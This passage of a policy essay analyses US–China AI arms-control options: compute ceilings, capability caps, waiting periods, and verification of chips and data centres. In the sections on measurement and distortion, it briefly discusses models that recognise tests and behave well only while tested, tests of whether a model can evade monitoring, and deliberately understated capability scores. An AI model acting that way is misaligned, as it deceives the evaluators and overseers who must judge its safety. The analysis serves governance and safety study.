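Kaplan's figure also poses a problem for the lower ceilings. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip performance, about 12,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden facilities become hard to detect below roughly 10,000 H100s, which means that many of this year's Claude models may have needed no more chips than a determined state could hide.

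Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion for domestic law. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently and so has more strong models between the two thresholds.

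McCandlish's last point also matters between states. Under an equal ceiling, the developer with the best methods gets the best model. This helps a country with few chips if it can find or copy those methods, but each of the usual remedies for an ageing ceiling makes that harder.

### Lowering the ceiling on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to lower the ceiling as methods improve. To offset sixfold annual progress, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year, 2.8 × 10²² after two and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. The third-year ceiling would be below the level at which monitoring would begin under the Scher draft.

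Parties that agree in advance on a schedule for lowering the ceiling have to guess how fast training methods will improve. If they plan for threefold improvement a year and get sixfold, after three years the ceiling has fallen by a factor of 27 while methods have improved by a factor of 216, so the ceiling allows eight times as much effective compute as they intended. If they overestimate the rate, the treaty soon forbids models that everyone considered harmless when it was signed.

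They could tie the reductions to measured progress instead. This would avoid the guess but reward secrecy, because any government that reported a better method would lower its own ceiling. Inspectors would see some of the progress in the runs they supervise, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to monitor runs well below the banned level. But inspectors would see much less of what a company had discovered and was keeping for later.

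A falling ceiling is worse than a fixed one for a party with fewer chips. Under a fixed ceiling, that party can keep improving its largest model through better methods alone. A falling ceiling prevents both parties from doing this, but the stronger one can still use its extra chips to run more copies of whatever models the treaty permits. Training smaller models would free up little computing capacity for the weaker party, since a run at 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 20,000 chips for only a day and a half. China might therefore prefer a fixed ceiling, which permits more capable models as methods improve, and the United States a falling one, even if both were equally worried about dangerous AI.

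### Restricting research, or sharing it

Scher and colleagues try to slow the ageing of compute ceilings by restricting the research that causes it. Their draft covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research into training across many small sites, and work on better AI chips or better ways of making them. Parties couldn't fund, publish or teach the work that the coalition prohibits. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep a compute ceiling meaningful for decades.

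The restriction might be feasible because few people do this work. The group estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a handful of researchers with ordinary computers. A ban on methods is also harder to word than a limit on FLOP, because an engineer who finds a way to train a medical model with less compute may have found a method that works for every other model.

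A ban would preserve whatever differences in methods exist when it begins. China would lose its own future improvements and the efficiency gains that, as ChinaTalk notes, its labs now adopt once American labs have proved them. But American labs have more compute for experiments, so a ban might also prevent them from widening their lead in methods.

The restrictions on chip research seem more clearly unfavourable to China. American companies already design most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. China is still building its industry, and the draft leaves unclear whether catching up with a process that TSMC already uses would count as a forbidden advance. Chips could move fairly freely between the parties, but transfers of the machines for making them would need the Executive Council's consent, which would give Washington a veto over China's purchases. The draft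 could therefore leave China with no legal way to end its dependence on foreign chips.

Developers would have to show the training code for every monitored run to inspectors from both countries, and the technical body would pass information about these runs to both governments. The draft contains protections for trade secrets, but Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Leaks would benefit the side with the weaker methods.

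Plan A, as backslashN describes it, is the reverse of a research ban. It would make algorithmic progress public, on the theory that this is safe if inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use it. This approach is the most generous to countries short of chips, which would get better methods for free, but it also makes the ceiling age fastest. backslashN worries that the theory may already be out of date after Kaplan's disclosure, because clusters too small to watch could soon be able to train dangerous models.

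### Limits on post-training and on older models

A ceiling on new training runs doesn't cover existing models, which developers can make much better with further training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3, three OpenAI models, had almost identical pretraining losses, but IT之家 reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning during post-training. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however much compute it uses. The Scher draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training.

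As worded, that limit applies to each post-training run, whether the model is old or new. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues explain that they mean it for models from before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 of these had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights (the internal numbers needed to run or modify a model) of many of them, so a treaty couldn't realistically stop people from using them, but it could try to stop large modifications. A developer might still divide the work into several runs of just under 10²³ FLOP, and the inspectors who approve each run would have to notice the pattern.

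The limit would be hardest on developers who rely on other people's models. A company with few chips can take a published model that it could never have trained itself and use its own compute to improve it. Under the Scher draft, it could use at most about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The treatment of older models also has a larger effect on the balance between the two countries. An equal ceiling gives both sides the same chance with new models, but the draft lets companies keep running their existing ones. Some American models used up to a hundred times more compute than the ceiling permits, and no Chinese developer could legally train a counterpart with today's methods. If research kept making training six times more efficient each year, China would need about 2.6 years to make up a hundredfold difference under the ceiling. If the research ban worked, China might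 never catch up, and the American lead of about half a year would become permanent. The United States would therefore give up only the chance to extend its lead, although Scher and colleagues list the loss of the lead itself among the drawbacks of their plan. China could reasonably ask for the older models to be retired or shared before it agreed to a ceiling below the compute used to train them.

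## Limits on capability and on the speed of progress

A ceiling on training compute weakens over time because it limits only one input to a model. A capability cap limits what the model can do, however it was built, so better methods don't weaken it. But inspectors would have to measure capability, which has no accepted unit. Limits on how fast AI may improve often have the same problem, because they require a way to measure improvement.

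### How a capability cap would work

Negotiators would choose the abilities that worry them, agree on a test for each and set a threshold. A developer whose model reached a threshold would have to stop training or using it until the developer could demonstrate adequate safeguards.

Some AI companies already follow voluntary rules of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Evaluators can test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10 per cent succeeded without the model and 30 per cent with it, the parties to an agreement would still have to decide whether that increase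 was too large.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing development until safety work could keep up. The essay later outlines checkpoints at which a developer whose model reaches a defined capability must show evidence of specific safety properties before going further. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he also considered limits on the computers used for training but thought developers could get around them more easily.

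In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The technology site Diario TI reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could then block a model's release, its further training or its use inside the company. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no values for them.

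If the United States and China adopted the same fixed threshold, it would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up, but it would not affect the American advantage in chips. The effect of a threshold that developers may pass once they have good safeguards is harder to predict. Aditya Sinha, a columnist in The New Indian Express, relays the sceptics' argument that certifying safeguards would freeze the existing ranking of companies. Between states, the advantage would go to whichever side could first satisfy the testers, which might not be the side with the best model.

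Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would ideally limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require each company to keep the existential risk it poses below 1 per cent a month. A company with excellent safeguards could then build very capable models. But a risk of 1 per cent a month compounds to about 11 per cent a year. Lifland and colleagues also concede that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. In a treaty between rivals, each side would have an incentive to judge the other's models too risky.

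### Waiting periods

Amodei's November essay also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement without human participation. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

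Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, 14-day waits add up to 84 days and 90-day waits to almost a year and a half.

The real delay would be shorter, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the old model speeds up research by a factor s₁ and the new one by s₂, a wait of w days costs

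days lost = w × (1 − s₁/s₂)

If the old model speeds up research by a factor of 1.7 and the new one by a factor of 2, a 90-day wait delays research by about two weeks and a 14-day wait by two days. If research goes twice as fast with the new model as with the old one, the delays rise to 45 days and seven days. A waiting period therefore slows development most when each generation greatly accelerates research, which is also when Amodei most wants to slow it.

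Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, with companies allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, so if only the United States adopted this rule, Chinese labs might do research with better AI than American labs were allowed to use. Even counting the extra lead from unreleased American models, the two sides would be roughly level. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would leave American labs ahead.

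If both countries had to wait equally long before using a new model, the leader would probably lose more time, because it has more chips to run AI researchers on and so gains more from a better model. The treaty would also have to apply the wait to foreign models. Otherwise, a Chinese lab could start using a newly released American model while its developer was still waiting.

The parties would also need to define which uses of the new model are forbidden. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development and takes some part in more than 90 per cent. Banning the new model from leading would therefore affect about a quarter of the work, while banning it from any involvement would affect nearly all of it.

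Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, conclude that no classification can match an activity's effect on capabilities. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel research that speeds up AI. Anthropic draws this line itself under its own 14-day rule, an arrangement Tech Trenches objects to in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

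### Why a speed limit is harder to check than a missile limit

Amodei's September essay models an international speed limit on the SALT talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can observe how fast an AI is improving itself. A building full of chips looks the same whether the chips are training a successor model or answering users' questions.

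I think the objection is weaker against a waiting period than against a limit on the rate of progress. Inspectors with access to a company's records could check when a model finished training and what staff used it for afterwards. Even with that access, they would find it much harder to check the rate of progress.

METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal Anthropic data and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a treaty had capped progress at twice the earlier pace, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic was well under the limit or 50% over it.

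Whether AI progress has accelerated also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four metrics it examined. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, METR estimated in November that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, but found no comparable acceleration in the company's scores on a broad capability index. A country could therefore comply with a speed limit under one measure while exceeding it under another.

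### Two ways to measure progress

OpenAI wants limits based on pretraining loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

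Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at perplexity scores of 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that companies agree on a limit and keep their models' scores above it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not name a first limit or a date.

Kaplan answered with two measurements of Anthropic's models. One is the pretraining loss, which can be compared only within a company because each company's losses come from different data. The other is a score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks after training is complete.

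| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A loss limit of 0.89 at OpenAI would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, because loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan regards loss as a guide to the least a model can do rather than the most.

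A loss limit could also push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can amplify bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for its smallest recent model to 2.67 for its largest, though Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Lorica (2026) mentions in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies would use the time below the limit to find better training methods.

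Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the index score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. Outside evaluators embedded in each company would check unreleased models too. Together these measures describe a model better than any single number, but negotiators would still have no single quantity to divide between two countries.

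### Why "60 per cent of the leader" has no fixed meaning

The naval negotiators of 1922 could agree to limit Japan to 60 per cent of American tonnage because a ton is the same for both sides and zero tons means no ships. A benchmark score of zero does not mean that a model has no capability, so the ratio between two scores depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose the leading model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the following model answers 54, a ratio of 60 per cent. If the testers add 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the scores become 190 and 154 and the ratio rises to 81 per cent, although neither model has changed.

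A combined index has the same weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's capability, C, and each benchmark's difficulty, D, from the rule

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Only the difference between C and D matters. Adding 100 to both changes none of the predicted scores, so the zero is a matter of choice. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the index's first scale and 150 on a later one.

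The next table applies a 60 per cent cap to Anthropic's November model, with three equally valid choices of zero.

| Zero set at a present score of | Leader's score | 60% of it | Limit on the present scale | Comparable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186.3 | 111.8 | 111.8 | Weaker than GPT-4o, from 2024 |
| 100 | 86.3 | 51.8 | 151.8 | Slightly stronger than o3, from 2025 |
| 150 | 36.3 | 21.8 | 171.8 | Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from mid-2026 |

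The same ratio could thus hold the follower more than two years behind or only a few months.

### Points, months and length of task

Because the index has no true zero, negotiators could limit the gap in index points. The gap would stay the same wherever the scale began, but the time it represents would change with the pace of progress. Anthropic's released models gained 10.5 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its internal models gained the same amount between August and November 2026. A follower held 10.5 points behind would have been eight months behind at the earlier pace and three months behind at the later one. The size of a point also depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

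A lag measured in months has a natural zero and needs no conversion. A treaty could limit the follower to whatever the leader could do six months earlier. But if the leader stopped advancing, the follower could legally catch up six months later. The leader would also have to reveal its internal models, because release dates are misleading. In September, Anthropic already had a model that scored 181.8, higher than Fable 5.2, which it released in November.

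The length of tasks that a model can complete looks the most promising, since it has a zero point and a familiar unit. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. The older model's time was 41 per cent of the newer one's, so it would have complied with a 60 per cent cap. If evaluators require success 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 71 per cent, and the older model would have broken the cap.

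A horizon also gives little information about work outside the tested tasks, which come mostly from software and related fields. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### What could distort the results

Testing relies on a model behaving as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts, which would undermine the evidence of safeguards that a capability cap requires. In Anthropic's comparison of four models, Fable 5.2 had the best misbehaviour score and also the highest test awareness, so Kaplan can't rule out that the awareness improved the score. OpenAI expects test awareness to increase as models improve.

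Models are better at some subjects than others, so any single capability score depends on which subjects the parties include and how heavily they weight each one. Suppose party A's best model answers 90 per cent of coding questions and 50 per cent of biology questions, and party B's answers 60 and 50 per cent. With equal weights, B has 79 per cent of A's score. Counting coding three times as heavily lowers that to 72 per cent, and counting biology three times as heavily raises it to 88. An absolute cap can avoid bargaining over weights by setting a separate threshold for each danger. It should have separate thresholds anyway, because a model with a modest average score may still be dangerous in biology.

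Developers would also gain from scoring badly. Kaplan points out that a company could worsen its pretraining loss at almost no cost, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining, and still sell an excellent finished model. To lower its index score, however, it would have to sell a worse product or deceive the evaluators. That deterrent is weaker for a state, which may have a military model with no customers and no public results. Lifland and colleagues recommend including private tests that developers can't prepare for, but two rival governments would first have to agree on who writes the questions and keeps them secret.

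A ratio cap would give both sides a reason to understate their capabilities. The follower would want a low score to stay within its limit, and the leader would want a low score because that would reduce the follower's limit.

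## Checking compliance: chips, data centres and the margin of error

Chip counts would be harder to understate than test scores, because chips are physical objects that somebody made, sold and plugged in. To check a national total or a ratio cap, inspectors need a complete count of each side's chips but do not need to know what the chips are doing. A per-run ceiling lets a state own any number of chips, so inspectors need proof of what the chips are doing. They must also be sure that their list includes every cluster large enough for a forbidden run. To check a capability cap, inspectors need access to the models and some assurance that the model they test is the one in use.

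*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could happen in a hidden data centre or during unexplained hours at a known one.

### Tracking chips from the factory

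One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. With so few suppliers, inspectors could follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging to a registered data centre. The parties could halt production at any factory whose output inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today and for some years, because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

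A register of chips goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if few old chips are retired, about a fifth of all capacity is less than three months old, and a register six days out of date misses 1.5 per cent of the total. A single census would therefore be of little use without continuous reports from the factories.

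Chips already sold are harder to account for. Researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million, or 5 per cent of the stock, unaccounted for. Governments could presumably do better, since they can demand sales records and use intelligence.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because better distributed training lets many small sites work as one. Once the chips are in a declared site, inspectors can count them, install cameras and check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they granted each other access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*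 adds that inspectors could work alongside a lab's staff and question them, as they do at banks and nuclear plants.

### Proving what the chips are doing

Counting chips is enough to check a national total, but checking a limit on each training run also requires measurements on site. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Network taps can record this traffic and sensors can record power use, and inspectors can compare both with what the developer declared. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of each group of, for example, 128 chips, which they think would need only minor changes to existing technology. The chips in a group could still be used to answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

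Power use alone is a poor guide to what a program does, so inspectors would also repeat some of the declared work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the developer commit in advance to records of what its chips did. Inspectors then choose records at random, and a separate cluster that both sides trust repeats the computation. If a fraction v of the records is false and the cluster repeats n of them, then

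chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 repeats give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000. These figures hold only if a repeat always exposes a false record, and Baker and colleagues list data and code designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

Inspectors can then subtract the verified work from everything the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieving 40 per cent of that, and 5 per cent of their time over 100 days is unexplained. That leaves about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP unaccounted for. This is less than 2 per cent of a run at a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP but enough for 17 runs at a ceiling of 10²⁴, so accounts accurate enough to enforce the looser ceiling may be useless for enforcing the stricter one.

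Security features built into the chips could supply some of the evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two that already exist. Platform attestation proves to an outsider that a chip is, for example, a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and proves which code ran there. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error but are also the most exposed to untrustworthy suppliers. China would have to trust a feature that Nvidia designed, and the United States would have to trust one from Huawei. Some older chips might need replacing.

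Confidential computing could also help enforce a capability cap. Testers could query a model without seeing its weights, and comparing the tested weights with the deployed ones would show whether the developer had submitted a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

Most of this equipment is not ready. In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that it will still be possible to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop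 where participants were still deciding on roadmaps for small demonstrations of network taps and verification clusters. They also thought the encryption required by the strictest security standards could make traffic harder for a tap to read. IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would at least let both sides test the equipment before they needed it.

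### Looking for undeclared chips

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, and interviews have precedents in arms control. How well either would work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other side's permission, but third parties may find it hard to verify the agencies' findings.

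Satellite images provide an independent check on permits and company statements, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. They work best on large sites, which have unusual cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones.

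The next table combines their findings on visibility with the time each hidden site would need to complete a forbidden run, again at 40 per cent of rated speed.

| Hidden H100s | How visible the site is | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
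| 10,000 | Satellites usually reveal it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 290 days |

Inspectors enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁷ could ignore any single site too small for a satellite to identify. At 10²⁴ they would have to find clusters of 100 chips, which satellites can't do. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could conceal facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

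### The margin of error

In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recommends an agreement between the United States and China that depends on knowing where the chips are. It estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). This is a forecast, since nobody has attempted such a count. Rodriguez and Cox, who presented the plan for 80,000 Hours in August 2026, estimated that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

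Suppose the United States holds 90 units of compute and China 10, and 1.5 per cent of all chips go untracked. If the missing 1.5 units are all American, inspectors have overlooked 1.7 per cent of the US total. If they are all Chinese, inspectors have overlooked 15 per cent of China's. In general, if a share u of all chips is missing and the stronger side holds R times as much as the weaker,

largest possible error in the weaker side's total = u × (1 + R)

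The same 1.5 per cent could amount to a quarter of the weaker side's chips at a ratio of 16:1, but no more than 3 per cent of either side's chips if the two sides were equal.

Cuts make the problem worse because they reduce only the chips each side has declared. The table compares the 1.5 hidden units with each side's limit under different rules.

| Limits for the US and China | Hidden units as share of US limit | Hidden units as share of China's limit |
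|---|---|---|
| Present holdings, 90 and 10 | 1.7% | 15% |
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 3% | 3% |
| Ratio of 5:3, at 50 and 30 | 3% | 5% |
| Both cut by half, to 45 and 5 | 3.3% | 30% |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 15% | 15% |
| Both cut by 90%, to 9 and 1 | 17% | 150% |

An equal ceiling of 50 leaves the most room for error of these rules, because China could hide 1.5 units and still be far below its limit. After a 90 per cent cut, the hidden chips could exceed China's entire allowance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, since a few hidden warheads matter much less to a state that already has a hundred.

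Smuggling shows how uncertain a real count can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's compute but roughly a third of China's. China had also bought legally or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, so its total was between 1.5 and 2.8 million across that range. If the United States had nine times the central estimate of China's total, the true ratio could be from 6:1 to 11:1.

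A treaty could give China a reason to declare these chips. Declaring them would raise its baseline under a percentage cut, and China could declare them without exceeding a high equal ceiling. But it would have to reveal chips that American law was meant to keep out of the country, and the US government might refuse to count them.

With a ratio cap, a dispute over one side's chips is also a dispute over the other side's limit. Suppose the ratio is 5:3 and the United States declares 81 units, while Chinese intelligence estimates 90. China's limit is 48.6 units on the American figure and 54 on the Chinese one. If China holds 52 units, it is complying according to Beijing and cheating according to Washington, even if both agree on the 52. With fixed limits, the parties would only have to argue about the chips of the state accused of cheating.

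The missing 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly three months if they were all in one place. A run that size would break every per-run ceiling proposed so far. Yet according to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert programme would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. In the discussion under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project gives a covert programme about a 10 per cent chance of reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040 without detection. The same person puts the chance that the agreement will dissolve or badly degrade by then at about 50 per cent. If the AI Futures Project's model is right about how slowly a covert programme would advance, verification that is too imprecise to enforce a per-run ceiling can still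 prevent a decisive breakout.

### What inspections would expose

A government may refuse inspections even if it is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal cheating often reveal weaknesses as well. In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. B will keep an agreement only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the total benefit of having a deal, G is what B would gain from success, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight B gives to the next period. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

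Suppose, for illustration, that δ is close to 1, k is zero, S is 2 and G is 10. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, A must be able to detect at least 44 per cent of attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, A must detect all of them. Faster breakouts therefore require much closer monitoring, which is a serious problem for AI if a forbidden training run takes only days.

Security limits how much monitoring a state can allow. The more A learns about B's forces, the better A would do in a conflict, and at some point A would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the agreement. If A needs more monitoring than B can safely allow, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, the two could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

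After the Gulf War, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed them although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went better. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that the United States couldn't accept them either. They settled for access to one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Confidential analysis of data from network taps is a similar attempt to check compliance for AI without exposing other secrets.

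Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for closed states, especially if the government or the military runs the sites. By that standard, a count of chips would expose China more than the United States, where private companies own most large data centres and the press reports on them. Washington would also learn how few chips China has. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections for a similar reason. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it considered this acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Site locations also matter more to the weaker side, because an attack that destroyed one unit of compute would eliminate a tenth of China's total but about 1 per cent of the United States' total.

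Inspections of code and models would expose the United States more than China, since leaks help the side with the weaker methods. China would therefore risk more by accepting inspections for a national total, and the United States by accepting them for a per-run ceiling or capability cap. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each side was complying could avoid much of this risk, but both governments would have to trust it with their secrets.

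### Whether AI has an equivalent of the ton

The naval treaties limited warship tonnage, but the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no comparable unit. Counting a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) reveals little about its abilities, and research that complies with a treaty looks the same as research that violates it. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, therefore supports talks with China but opposes any binding limit.

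Research on older technologies lends some support to this view. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, looking at how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones and how widely each technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Arms control has nearly always failed in what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is in use everywhere, as with drones and cyber weapons. Inspectors need intrusive access to recognise a violation, and that access reveals too much other information. AI software seems to belong in the dead zone.

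The case for counting chips starts with how unusual they are. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so hardly anyone owns one by accident. It proposes registering and inspecting factories, buyers and data centres, much as the United States does with makers and sellers of addictive medicines. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute because training a single frontier model would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

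R Street's objection is strong against a capability cap but much weaker against a cap on a national total, which covers military and civilian chips alike. Inspectors then don't have to tell the two uses apart. This makes AI chips more like warships, which Vaynman and Volpe class as widely used but easy to recognise. States have limited warships with the help of intelligence and restricted access.

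Even so, chips are less uniform than tons. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled stock is 466,000 chips, equivalent to 663,000 H100s. This conversion compares chips by their speed at 8-bit calculations, and a different measure could change the exchange rate between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. The parties would have to agree on a rate for each new design, and any change would alter both sides' totals.

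## When a state gains by signing and by keeping its word

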